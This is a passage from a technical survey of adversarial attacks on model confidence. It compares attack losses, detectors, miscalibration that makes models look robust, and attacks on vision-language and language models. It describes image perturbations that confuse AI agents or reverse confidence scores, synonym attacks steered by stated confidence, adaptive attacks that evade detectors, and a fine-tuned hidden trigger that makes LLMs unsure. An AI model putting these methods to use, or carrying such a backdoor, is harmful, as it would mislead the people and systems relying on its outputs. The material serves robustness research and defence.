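*MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022) is an early comparison of attack objectives with the classifier and budget held fixed. The attacks targeted a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a small convolutional network on handwritten digits. Neither network had a defence, so the success rates are a poor guide to attacks on today's robust models, but the differences between objectives are still informative.

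With p for the clean output, p′ for the attacked one and y for the true class, the attacker maximises one of these:

- **Cross-entropy:** −ln p′_y
- **KL divergence:** Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / p′ₖ)
- **Fisher–Rao distance:** 2 arccos(Σₖ √(pₖ p′ₖ))
- **Gini impurity:** 1 − √(Σₖ p′ₖ²)

The Fisher–Rao distance between the clean and attacked outputs is twice the angle between the vectors formed by the square roots of their probabilities. It ranges from 0 to π. For small changes, KL divergence is about half the square of this distance, so the two objectives push the output in nearly the same direction at first.

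Gini impurity uses neither the true label nor the clean prediction. It is highest for a uniform output, so maximising it amounts to an underconfidence attack that doesn't check the label.

For a benign scan with the clean output (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), the objectives score the four attacked outputs from the first section as follows:

| Attacked output | Answer | Cross-entropy | KL | Fisher–Rao | Gini |
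|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.35, 0.20) | right | 0.799 | 0.128 | 0.513 | 0.396 |
| (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) | right | 0.051 | 0.338 | 0.716 | 0.049 |
| (0.40, 0.45, 0.15) | wrong | 0.916 | 0.189 | 0.625 | 0.380 |
| (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | wrong | 2.996 | 1.616 | 1.640 | 0.097 |

Only cross-entropy ranks both wrong answers above both right ones. Fisher–Rao, like KL, ranks a more confident right answer above a less confident wrong one, and Gini is highest for an output that keeps the label.

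The measured success rates follow this pattern. The table gives the average share of attacks that fooled the classifier. The ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ rows use PGD alone, and the ℓ∞ row averages PGD with two related gradient attacks:

| Images and budget | Cross-entropy | KL | Gini | Fisher–Rao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂, 0.125 | 39% | 27% | 24% | 22% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂, 0.5 | 93% | 60% | 64% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂, 2 | 94% | 61% | 70% | 52% |
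| CIFAR-10, ℓ₁, 40 | 95% | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 0.03125 | 92% | 62% | 71% | 51% |
| Digits, ℓ₂, 2 | 63% | 44% | 28% | 40% |
| Digits, ℓ₁, 40 | 85% | 58% | 54% | 70% |

Cross-entropy causes the most misclassification in every row, but the order of the other three losses changes with the data and the norm. Granese and colleagues say cross-entropy's lead is unsurprising because the classifier was trained with the same loss. That does not explain why KL's misclassification rate levels off at about 61% on CIFAR-10 when the ℓ₂ budget grows from 0.5 to 2. Most of the remaining images could still be misclassified, since attacks using cross-entropy succeeded on them.

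The starting point may be the cause, because KL rises in every direction from the clean prediction. If the random start happens to make the model slightly more confident, PGD keeps raising the confidence and the label never changes. Roughly half of all starts might do this, which would fit the 52% for Fisher–Rao and the 61% for KL. Pseudo-attacks count as failures here. Granese and colleagues did not test this explanation, but running the attack from several random starts would.

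### Newer losses that aim at the label

Later work has mostly refined the losses that target the label directly. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, compared four of them on 29 of the most robust public image classifiers. Every attack used 100 steps of PGD, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on the two CIFAR collections and 4/255 on ImageNet. These are the average accuracies under attack, so lower values mean a stronger attack:

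| Loss to maximise | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, −ln p_y | 70.5% | 41.1% | 56.7% |
| DLR | 68.6% | 38.4% | 56.3% |
| Logit margin, max zⱼ − z_y | 68.6% | 38.2% | 55.6% |
| Probability margin, max pⱼ − p_y | 68.3% | 37.7% | 54.3% |

The probability margin, which Xie and colleagues introduced, was the strongest loss on all 29 models. The ranking of the other losses is less settled. Cross-entropy beat DLR on eight of the eleven ImageNet models, and its average there is worse only because it did badly on one model.

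Xie and colleagues show that the gradient of the probability margin is a weighted sum of two cross-entropy gradients, one pushing the true class down and one pushing its closest rival up. Suppose the attack has brought the benign scan to (0.45, 0.35, 0.20). The gradients at the logits are then

cross-entropy: (−0.55, 0.35, 0.20)
probability margin: (−0.405, 0.385, 0.020)

Cross-entropy still puts over a third of its upward push on "inflamed", the third-ranked class. The probability margin puts only a twentieth there, and none when the top two classes tie. It spreads its push more widely when they are far from a tie.

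For a correct prediction, this is the gap objective used in Obadinma and colleagues' underconfidence attack. Their attack stops when the top two classes tie, whereas Xie and colleagues' attack continues past that point. The same formula can therefore produce either a correct prediction with low confidence or a wrong prediction, depending on whether the attack checks that the label hasn't changed.

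Cross-entropy can fail as an attack loss even when the attacker may change the image completely. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and a budget of 255/255 could not bring one classifier's accuracy to zero, even after extensive tuning. That budget allows the attacker to substitute an image of another class, so the failure came from the search. The researchers switched to a loss they call DLR, but their formula omits the DLR denominator, which leaves the plain logit margin.

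### Success and detectability are separate

An attack that changes fewer labels may still be the better choice if a detector misses it. Granese and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that separates two clusters of 300 points each, one around (1, 1) and the other around (−1, −1). They set each attack's budget to cut the network's accuracy to 50%, which took 1.2 for cross-entropy and 5 for Gini. The cross-entropy attack moved points deep into the other class's region, while the Gini attack left them near the boundary, where the network's confidence is lowest.

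A detector trained on cross-entropy attacks fell from 71% accuracy to 62% when tested on Gini attacks, and one trained on Gini attacks fell from 87% to 63% when tested on cross-entropy attacks. The unequal budgets may account for some of this, since points that moved further are easier to tell apart from clean ones.

The effect is larger on real images. Feature squeezing is a detector that simplifies the image, for example by reducing the number of colours, and compares the model's predictions before and after. Granese and colleagues set it to catch 95% of the successful attacks and measured how many clean images it also flagged. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ₂ attacks, it flagged an average of 36.9% of clean images for KL and 67.2% for Gini. The paper reports an average of 31.2% for cross-entropy, but the rows used to calculate it average 37.2%, so cross-entropy and KL were about equally detectable.

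These averages also include three attacks that don't use the chosen objective. With PGD alone, the false alarm rate averaged 25% for both cross-entropy and KL, and 68% for Gini. A larger budget made the cross-entropy and KL attacks much easier to detect. For cross-entropy, the rate fell from 68.9% at a budget of 0.125 to 3.6% at 2, while for Gini it fell only from 76.9% to 68.0%.

Granese and colleagues say this is because points near the boundary resemble clean ones. The way the outputs before and after squeezing are compared may also matter. If squeezing restores the right answer, an output of (0, 1) moves to about (1, 0), and the two probabilities change by a total of about 2. An output of (0.5, 0.5) can change by at most 1, so it stands out less.

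However, Gini attacks are not always stealthy. Under ℓ₁, they were the easiest attacks for LID to detect. LID is a detector based on how the network's internal features are distributed around an input. At the largest ℓ₁ budget, its AUROC was 93.3% for Gini and 83.8% for Fisher–Rao.

MEAD attacks each image with every objective and counts a detection as successful only if the detector catches every version that fools the classifier. By this standard, LID's average AUROC under ℓ₁ was 50.8%, although it scored at least 69.1% against each objective alone. In their 2023 follow-up, Granese and colleagues combine several detectors by choosing the output distribution that minimizes the largest KL divergence from any single detector's output.

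### Wrong answers that look safer than right ones

Low confidence is the simplest warning sign, and ordinary attacks turn it upside down. Kalita and Singh attacked 14 CIFAR-10 networks with ten steps of PGD on the true label. They then asked how well confidence separates clean images from attacked ones. These are the AUROCs, with clean images expected to score higher, so 0.5 is guessing:

| Score | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
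|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency score | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Shift in internal features | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

At the largest budget, the model was more confident on the attacked image in almost 98% of pairs. A hospital that reviews only the scans its model is least confident about would miss these. It could catch this attack by flagging unusually high confidence instead, but an attacker could respond by stopping the attack as soon as the label changes.

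The consistency score comes from the Decision Consistency Framework, which applies six mild changes to the image: a small rotation, more brightness, more contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression. The score is the average of two numbers, the share of changes that leave the predicted label the same and 1 minus the mean change in confidence. Attacked images score lower because the perturbation often stops working when the image changes slightly. The shift in the model's internal features under the same six changes detected attacked images even better than the consistency score.

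The score helps only when something has corrupted the model's confidence. On clean data it was worse than plain confidence at finding errors, and on the main group of networks it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

An attacker who knows about the detector can train against it. Kalita and Singh's adaptive attack maximises the cross-entropy minus λ times a penalty for instability under the six changes. They ran it on four of the networks:

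| Budget | λ | Attacks that change the answer | Consistency AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

With λ = 5 the detector rates attacked images as safer than clean ones, but more than 90% of those attacks fail to change the model's answer. The middle setting is more worrying because, with a budget of 8/255, it changes 86% of the answers and the detector does only moderately better than guessing. Kalita and Singh did not try stronger adaptive attacks, so 0.67 is probably not the worst case.

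### How a model's own confidence distorts the test

The divergence also depends on how confident the model was before the attack. Suppose a model with two classes has a logit difference of 2, and an attack flips the label by changing the difference to −1. The KL from the clean prediction is 0.83. If the developer multiplies all the logits by 5, the attack still flips the label, but the KL is 5.0. If the developer divides them by 5, the KL is 0.04. We therefore can't use a threshold on the divergence to determine how many labels an attack flips unless the models' logits have the same scale.

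The scale also affects whether the attack works, which can make a weak model look robust. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested this on classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. They used temperature scaling to change the models' confidence without changing their predicted labels. Then they ran attacks that alter words or letters, guided by how the probabilities change.

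Their remedy is to find the adversarial texts on a rescaled copy of the model and then submit them to the original. They set the copy's temperature either by ordinary calibration or by searching for the value that makes the attack strongest. These are the accuracies under PWWS, an attack that replaces words:

| Model | Average clean confidence | Direct attack | After calibration | After the search |
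|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.1% | 20.4% | – | – |
| Logits scaled up | 99.98% | 59.3% | 20.5% | 20.9% |
| Logits scaled down | 50.00007% | 25.2% | 27.6% | 20.9% |
| DDi-AT | 99.97% | 61.1% | 23.1% | 22.2% |

Scaling up the logits in a copy of the model seemed to triple its robustness, although the copy gave the same answer as the original to every text. When almost every probability is close to 1, the attack cannot identify which word matters. Rescaling the copy's logits removed nearly all of the apparent gain.

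This can happen by accident, as it did with DDi-AT, a training method meant to make models robust. Raina and colleagues traced the extreme confidence of models trained with DDi-AT to a step that normalises the gradients during training. Adding this step to other training methods had the same effect.

Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, found similar distortions in images. They examined 19 CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to resist attacks. Two were far more confident than the rest, with an average confidence of 0.948 compared with 0.666, and another two never exceeded 0.51. Testing these four using PGD with cross-entropy overstated their accuracy under attack by more than seven percentage points compared with the strongest known attacks.

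Their own loss, Jitter, works as follows:

1. Divide the logits by the largest absolute logit, multiply by 10 and apply softmax.
2. Add random noise to the resulting probabilities, so that the attack explores more of the wrong classes.
3. Maximise the Euclidean distance between the result and the one-hot true label.
4. Once the answer is wrong, divide this distance by the size of the perturbation, which makes the attack look for a smaller one.

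The table compares the four unusual classifiers with TRADES. Each attack used 100 steps of Auto-PGD and a budget of 8/255:

| Training method | Confidence | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | DLR | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted hidden space | very high | 19.1% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| MMA training | very high | 50.1% | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.9% |
| Manifold regularisation | very low | 52.3% | 47.8% | 21.3% | 7.5% |
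| Hypersphere embedding | very low | 61.6% | 55.4% | 56.3% | 54.5% |
| TRADES | ordinary | 54.8% | 53.5% | 53.6% | 53.1% |

Jitter was the strongest loss on all 19 models, but on 15 of them it beat the next best by less than one point. Schwinn and colleagues tuned the noise separately for each model, which gave Jitter a small advantage.

Testing with cross-entropy alone can greatly overstate a model's robustness. The model with manifold regularisation had an accuracy of 52.3% under cross-entropy, close to that of TRADES, but only 7.5% under Jitter. Rescaling the logits lowered the accuracy to 18.3%, and the noise accounted for most of the remaining drop.

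Schwinn and colleagues explain that an underconfident model's loss barely changes from one step to the next. This is incomplete, since PGD uses only the gradient's sign, not its size. Concentrating on one rival class isn't enough either, because the logit margin does that and still left 47.8%. DLR and the rescaled cross-entropy both divide by a number that depends on the logits. This changes the gradient's direction as well as its size, which may be why they succeed.

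### Objectives compared

The table lists these results alongside those for the label-preserving and targeted attacks. The percentages come from different models and budgets, so only those from the same study are comparable.

| Objective | Expected effect on confidence | Expected effect on the label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise cross-entropy from the true label | Falls until the label changes, then rises in the wrong class | Usually changes | 94% success on CIFAR-10 (ℓ₂, budget 2) in Granese and colleagues; attacked images more confident than clean ones in Kalita and Singh |
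| Raise the probability margin | The same, with more weight on one rival | Changes most often | Strongest of four losses on all 29 models in Xie and colleagues |
| Raise KL from the clean prediction | Can go either way | Changes less often | 61% in the same test by Granese and colleagues |
| Raise Fisher–Rao distance from the clean prediction | Can go either way | Changes less often | 52% in the same test |
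| Raise Gini impurity, no label check | Falls | Changes if the output crosses the boundary | 70% in the same test, 28% on digits |
| Approach a target on other classes | Depends on how far the target spreads | Changes if the output gets close enough | 99.9% success with one chosen class in Zhang and Wu |
| Narrow the gap between the top two, with a label check | Falls towards a tie | Stays | Average confidence from 0.916 to 0.465 in Obadinma and colleagues |
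| Approach a one-hot target on the predicted class | Rises | Stays | Lower entropy and unchanged accuracy in Ledda and colleagues |

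## Do these attacks work on language and vision-language models?

A classifier produces one distribution for each input, while a language model produces one for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. Each of these distributions covers a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens or more. With 100,000 tokens, the maximum entropy is ln 100,000 ≈ 11.5 nats, compared with 1.1 for the hospital's three classes. Vision-language models also generate text this way, but they accept images as well, which an attacker can alter with PGD.

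The simplest way to get a confidence score from a language or vision-language model is to multiply or average the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. This score depends on length and wording as well as content. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.95 each have a product of only 0.60. To see the effect of wording, suppose a model completing "The tissue is" gives "benign" a probability of 0.45, "harmless" 0.40 and "malignant" 0.15. The top token has only 0.45, although the model gives 0.85 to the tissue not being cancer. An attacker could lower the score without changing the medical meaning by moving a little probability from "benign" to "harmless". Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, therefore describe token probability as mainly a measure of confidence in the wording.

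Another method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether the answer is right. Users can also ask the model how sure it is. The model generates this number as text, so it isn't calculated from the token probabilities by a formula.

### Raising the entropy of the next token

Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2026), in *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, alter an image so that several vision-language models become unsure how to begin their answer:

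maximise (1/J) Σⱼ H(pⱼ(x + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here J is the number of models, and pⱼ is model j's distribution for the first token of its answer, restricted to the 50 tokens with the highest logits. For a fixed set of 50 tokens, this objective is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL to uniform, as in the underconfidence attacks on classifiers. The entropy is at most ln 50 ≈ 3.91 nats. The attack transferred less well to other models when the researchers used only five tokens, and the optimisation became unstable when they used the whole vocabulary.

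They started from a screenshot of the BBC homepage and ran 50 PGD steps against four open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Their measure divides the entropy on the attacked image by the entropy on the clean image or on one with random noise, whichever is higher. These are the best average ratios:

| Attack | Any pixel value allowed | Budget 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image, full access to the models | 5.08 | 2.30 |
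| Whole image, tested on a model from another family | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Central patch covering 8% of the image, full access | 1.94 | – |

The entropy on the clean image was below 0.6 nats for every model, so a ratio of 2.30 means the average entropy rose to about 1.4 nats at most, far below that of a uniform distribution. Almost none of the effect transferred with the small budget.

Hoscilowicz and Janicki also gave the images to seven proprietary models and asked for a description. With no limit on the pixel changes and the most successful step size, GPT-5.1, GPT-o3, GPT-4o and Nova Pro described things that were not there. GPT-5.1, for example, described a football match. Grok 4 refused to answer, and the attack failed on Gemini 2.5 and 3.0. With a budget of 0.01, all seven described the original website accurately.

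The unlimited attack turns the screenshot into visible noise, so Gemini 3.0's description of it as "corrupted static or noise" was accurate. The proprietary models weren't tested on random noise for comparison, but images made with a larger step size fooled none of them, so noise alone may not be enough. All seven models are now at least a year old.

The attack doesn't preserve the answer, and the reader may see no sign of doubt. In the most extreme cases, the open models repeated themselves. In others, they produced text saying they could not see the image, switched language or confidently described objects that did not exist. Doubt may not show in the text, probably because each token becomes part of the input for the next. The first token may be uncertain, but once it is chosen, the model can continue fluently from there. Software can check a classifier's output for high entropy and treat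 it as a warning, but a service that shows only the text hides the entropy.

The attack is meant to be used as a visible patch that stops AI agents from operating a website. The patch would have to work on models unknown to the attacker and survive compression and resizing. Published tests of the patch cover only the models used to create it.

### Changing the confidence while the answer stays identical

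Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, published in August, extend Galil and El-Yaniv's attack to complete written answers, in which every character has to stay the same. The attacker has full access to the model and may change each colour value in the image by up to 8 steps:

1. Choose a confidence score to attack, and push it down if the answer is right or up if it is wrong.
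2. Take 15 PGD steps on the image.
3. At each step, check that every token in the answer still leads its closest rival by at least 1 in the logits.
4. Among the images that pass, keep the one whose score has moved furthest in the harmful direction.
5. Let the model answer again from this image, and discard the question if the text differs at all.

The researchers tested four open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on three collections of questions about images. For each of the twelve combinations of model and collection, they used 1,000 questions, half of which the model had answered correctly. They attacked seven confidence scores: the token probability, several probes, measures of how stable the answer is when the internal state changes slightly, and combinations of these. Only 41 of the 12,000 answers changed, and the researchers discarded them.

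Before the attack, the median AUROC across the scores was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and collection (0.5 is chance). After the attack, the median was at most 0.09 for every combination of model and collection, so wrong answers almost always ranked above right ones. Of the 84 AUROCs, one for each score on each combination, 83 were below 0.5.

This attack uses the true answers to choose its direction. An attacker without them can instead push high scores down and low scores up. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this on two of the probes, and the AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46, a strong result for an attacker who doesn't know the answers. In one case the clean AUROC was 0.814, so reversing the ranking completely would have given 0.186, and the attack reached 0.293.

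The one exception shows where a score can resist. The AUROC is the share of right–wrong pairs that a score ranks correctly, so it splits into pairs with the same answer text and pairs with different texts:

AUROC = w · A_same + (1 − w) · A_different

Here w is the share of pairs with the same text, which is about half on POPE, a collection of yes-or-no questions. For the model InternVL, the attack could make the score ranges of nearly all same-text pairs overlap, and A_same fell to 0.002. For Molmo, the attack moved one probe's scores so little that only 36% of these ranges overlapped. A_same stayed at 0.567 and A_different at 0.467, which gives an AUROC of 0.520, too close to 0.5 to show that the probe still worked.

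Long answers were harder to attack. When the models wrote out their reasoning, typically in 77 to 97 tokens, only about 3% of the attack steps left the answer intact. (Molmo's answers were already fairly long without a special prompt.) The AUROC of the token probability still fell on all four models, from an already low 0.52 to 0.63 to below 0.5. The AUROC of the two probes tested fell to between 0.38 and 0.43 on Gemma and Molmo, but stayed between 0.58 and 0.62 on InternVL and LLaVA. Neither model size nor answer length explains this difference.

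### Does the effect need a different output distribution?

Keeping the answer identical fixes only the top token at each position. The other probabilities can still change, and this attack moved the distribution by as much as 2.6 nats. The confidence scores might therefore correctly reflect a change in the model's output.

To test this, Khanmohammadi and colleagues repeated the attack with a limit on the KL divergence from the clean output:

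KL(p(x)‖p(x + δ)) ≤ κ at every token of the answer

In earlier attacks this divergence was the quantity to maximise. Here it is a constraint, and the attack still aims at the confidence score but rejects any step that exceeds κ. The share of the effect that survives is

(clean AUROC − AUROC with the limit) / (clean AUROC − AUROC without it)

If the effect depended entirely on changes in the output distribution, this share should approach zero as κ does. The table shows the results for SAPLMA, a probe that reads the internal state at the last token of the answer, averaged over the three collections:

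| Model | Clean AUROC | No limit | κ = 0.2 | κ = 0.05 | Share surviving at 0.2 | Share surviving at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 55% | 22% |
| Molmo2-4B | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 50% | 23% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 53% | 24% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 88% | 75% |

For the SAPLMA probe, an average of 62% of the effect survives at 0.2 nats across all four models, and 36% at 0.05 nats. Without Gemma, these averages would be 53% and 23%. For a second probe, the averages across all four models are 69% and 40%.

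Both limits still allow sizable changes to the output. Changing the hospital's output from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.45, 0.35, 0.20) uses 0.128 nats, which is within the 0.2 limit. Even a limit of 0.05 nats allows a change to (0.55, 0.30, 0.15). So although half the effect remains at 0.2 nats for the three smaller models, this is weak evidence that confidence can change independently of the output. At 0.05 nats the attack still makes the probe less useful, but on average it no longer reverses the ranking.

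The evidence from Gemma is stronger. Its output is very sensitive to the image, and changing pixels by a single colour step moves it by 0.114 nats on average. Under the 0.2 limit, text sampled from Gemma with and without the attack differed no more than two sets of clean samples did, yet the probe's AUROC under attack was only 0.15. At least in this model, an attack can reverse a confidence score without noticeably changing what the model writes. The test used only 100 to 150 questions per combination, and it covered only two probes, so it doesn't show how the other scores would behave.

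A probe's score can change a lot while the answer stays the same. This may be because the probe also reads directions in the model's internal state other than the eight main ones that determine the answer. In the attack without a KL limit, less than 1% of the movement in that state was along those eight directions.

### What happens to a system that relies on the score

Khanmohammadi and colleagues simulated a system that accepts an answer only if a probe-based score is above a threshold, set to let through 10% of wrong answers on clean images. At its natural error rate, InternVL answered 89.5% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. Of the answers the system accepted, 96.1% were right on clean images, but only 42.8% were right when the attack targeted the score. In all twelve combinations, the attacked system did worse than one that accepted every answer.

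A second model can judge the answer instead. Over twelve pairs of models, the judge's average AUROC was 0.655 on clean images and 0.571 on images altered to attack only the first model. The average fell to 0.480 when the attacker could query the judge's score, and to 0.287 when the attacker had full access to the judge. The judge helps mainly when the attacker can neither query its score nor access the model.

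The perturbations also transferred poorly between models. Attacks that lowered the token probability's AUROC by 0.44 to 0.76 on the model they were made for lowered it by at most 0.05 on another. A single pattern applied to every image had hardly more effect than random noise. The attack therefore mainly threatens open models, where the attacker can compute gradients for each image.

### Confidence that the model states in words

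Commercial services often hide token probabilities, leaving a black-box attacker only label changes to guide the attack. Formento and colleagues instead ask the model how confident it is, and use its replies to measure their progress towards making it answer wrongly.

They ask the model for several guesses, then for a rating of each from "lowest" to "highest". The ratings become points, from 1 to 5, and each class's share of the points serves as its probability. The attack replaces up to five words with synonyms, one at a time, and keeps a replacement if it lowers the share of the current class. The table compares its success rate with the better of two attacks that see only the label:

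| Model and task | Label only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, film reviews | 9.7% | 19.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, news topics | 26.7% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, yes-or-no questions | 29.7% | 45.7% |
| Mistral-7B, film reviews | 16.1% | 17.9% |
| Mistral-7B, news topics | 26.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B, yes-or-no questions | 31.0% | 39.3% |

On film reviews with Llama, a successful attack took about 26 queries, compared with 83 for the stronger label-only attack. The method succeeded most often on yes-or-no questions, where stated confidence was worst at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC about 0.65). This counts against Formento and colleagues' argument that the method works because stated confidence is well calibrated. The models were right on only 60% of the yes-or-no questions, so many of their answers may have been close to guesses and easy to flip. The attacker needs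 a confidence score that responds to changes in the text, but the score does not have to be accurate.

Other attacks try to lower the stated confidence itself. Two of the researchers behind the calibration attacks on classifiers, Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, search for small changes to a question that reduce the number the model gives:

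minimise stated confidence(x′), subject to similarity(x, x′) > τ

This objective doesn't require the model's answer to stay the same. The tests covered Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo on general, medical and reasoning questions, with four ways of asking for confidence. An attack using random synonyms, swapped words and deletions lowered confidence by only 7.6 percentage points on average. Confidence fell in 42.5% of cases, and the average drop in those cases was 17.6 points. But the attack changed 42% of the answers that had been right and 74% of those that had been wrong. The same attack lowered the confidence of the larger Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o by about 5 points.

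Ordinary text attacks, which try only to change the answer, lowered stated confidence by 5% at most. Before a classifier's label changes, its top class must tie with another, so its confidence usually dips, but a language model can change its answer and still output a stated confidence of 90%.

Obadinma and Zhu also optimised a fixed string of words that lowers confidence on many questions. On Llama-3-8B, it lowered average confidence by 10.3 points, while random words lowered it by 0.3. The optimised string changed 56% of the correct answers, but random words also changed 45%. Optimising the string therefore explains most of the fall in confidence but only a small part of the changed answers.

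### Training the uncertainty into the model

An attacker who can alter the model's weights doesn't need to search for a perturbation. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, fine-tuned language models to become unsure whenever a hidden trigger appears in a multiple-choice question. The loss has two parts:

λ · KL(u‖p on triggered questions) + cross-entropy to the model's original answer

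The first part is the forward KL divergence to a uniform distribution u over the answer options. The second part keeps the original answer the most probable, much as the true-label term does in Cheng and colleagues' underconfidence attack. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally.

The researchers used 2,000 questions to train four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, then tested them on a different kind of task. With the simplest trigger, uncertainty rose on every question for three models and on 97.2% of questions for the fourth, Yi-34B. The effect mostly persisted when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, though the rate fell to 76.8% for Mistral-7B. On biomedical questions, Mistral's rate was 57.2%, while the other three models' rates stayed high.

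Zeng and colleagues count any increase in uncertainty as a success, so a tiny rise counts as much as a nearly uniform output. The success rates show that the trigger reliably raises uncertainty, but not by how much. The attacker also has to get someone to use the altered model, for example by publishing it as a fine-tuned version of a popular one.

### What carries over from image classifiers

The same mathematics applies whenever the model chooses from a fixed list. A multiple-choice question with six options is a six-class problem, and a probe is a classifier with two classes, "right answer" and "wrong answer". Raising the probe's score on a wrong answer is therefore a standard targeted attack on a small classifier, with the extra condition that the text must not change. This may be why Galil and El-Yaniv's method works so well on vision-language models.

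Attacks on free text need a different kind of target, because a uniform distribution over the vocabulary would produce gibberish. To make a model answer coherently but split its probability between diagnoses, an attacker has to group all the wordings of each diagnosis and set a target for the groups, which none of the attacks here does.

Transfer between models looks weaker than it did for classifiers, but the comparison isn't fair because Galil and El-Yaniv used ten source networks trained for the same task as the target, whereas Khanmohammadi and colleagues used only one source model. An attack built on many vision-language models might transfer better.

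Replacing one word in a text can change the model's answer, just as flipping one edge can change a graph network's prediction. Lowering confidence without changing the answer is therefore harder with text than with images, and neither of the two studies that altered questions to change a model's stated confidence tried to do it.

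## Which defences work, and how should they be tested?

Most defences against adversarial attacks try to keep the label fixed, but a model's confidence can change almost freely even when its label doesn't. Suppose a two-class model gives a scan a 0.99 probability of being benign, and the permitted changes to the scan can lower that to 0.51 but no further. The label never changes, so the scan is counted as safe in a test of accuracy under attack. But the attacker can choose almost any confidence between 0.51 and 0.99, and so can decide whether a hospital with a threshold of 0.90 accepts the diagnosis or sends the scan to a doctor.

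### The uncertainty span

*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, a follow-up by Ledda and colleagues to their 2023 attacks, measures this freedom directly. The uncertainty span of an input is the distance between the highest and lowest entropy an attacker can reach within the budget:

span(x) = max H(p(x + δ)) − min H(p(x + δ)), both over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In the example above, the entropy is 0.693 nats at a confidence of 0.51 and 0.056 at 0.99. If the attacker can't raise the confidence above 0.99, the entropy spans 0.637 nats out of a possible 0.693.

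The researchers estimate the upper end by using PGD to minimise the forward KL to the uniform distribution, and the lower end by minimising the forward KL to a one-hot target on the predicted class. The measured spans are lower bounds, because a better attack could only widen them.

The paper argues that adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, narrows the span. Take two classes, A and B, and an input whose true label is A with probability z. Ordinary training with cross-entropy is best served by an output of exactly z. In adversarial training, an attacker shifts the output by β away from whichever label is correct, so a model that gives A the probability α has an expected loss of

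−z ln(α − β) − (1 − z) ln(1 − α − β)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best α:

α = z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.90 and β = 0.20, α is 0.74, and the entropy on the clean input rises from 0.33 to 0.57. The researchers conclude that adversarially trained models are inherently underconfident. An overconfidence attack therefore has to lower the entropy by more to reach a given low value. Underconfidence attacks should also be less effective, because two-class entropy peaks exactly where the predicted label changes, and adversarial training keeps the attacker from reaching that point.

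Both steps are weaker than they look. An attacker who is stopped at 0.51 has already reached 99.97% of the maximum entropy. The formula for α also assumes that β is the same at every confidence level, but softmax makes probabilities near 0 and 1 harder to move. If the attacker can instead shift the log-odds by a fixed amount of 1, the same calculation gives α = 0.957, so training would raise the model's confidence above 0.90. The researchers call the theory a compass and note that it covers only two classes and an idealised equilibrium.

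The measurements are better evidence. They cover 23 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with 8,000 test images for each collection. The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and each attack took 150 PGD steps. Alongside the span, the researchers computed a signed calibration error, which is positive when a model is underconfident. These are six of the models:

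| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under label attacks | Mean span | Signed error, no attack | After underconfidence attack | After overconfidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (C2) | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.335 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 (C11) | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.368 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 (C1) | 87.0% | 49.3% | 0.821 | 0.09 | 0.22 | −0.06 |
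| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 (C14) | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.920 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L (I8) | 78.0% | 58.5% | 1.348 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (I1) | 62.6% | 29.2% | 2.272 | 0.06 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

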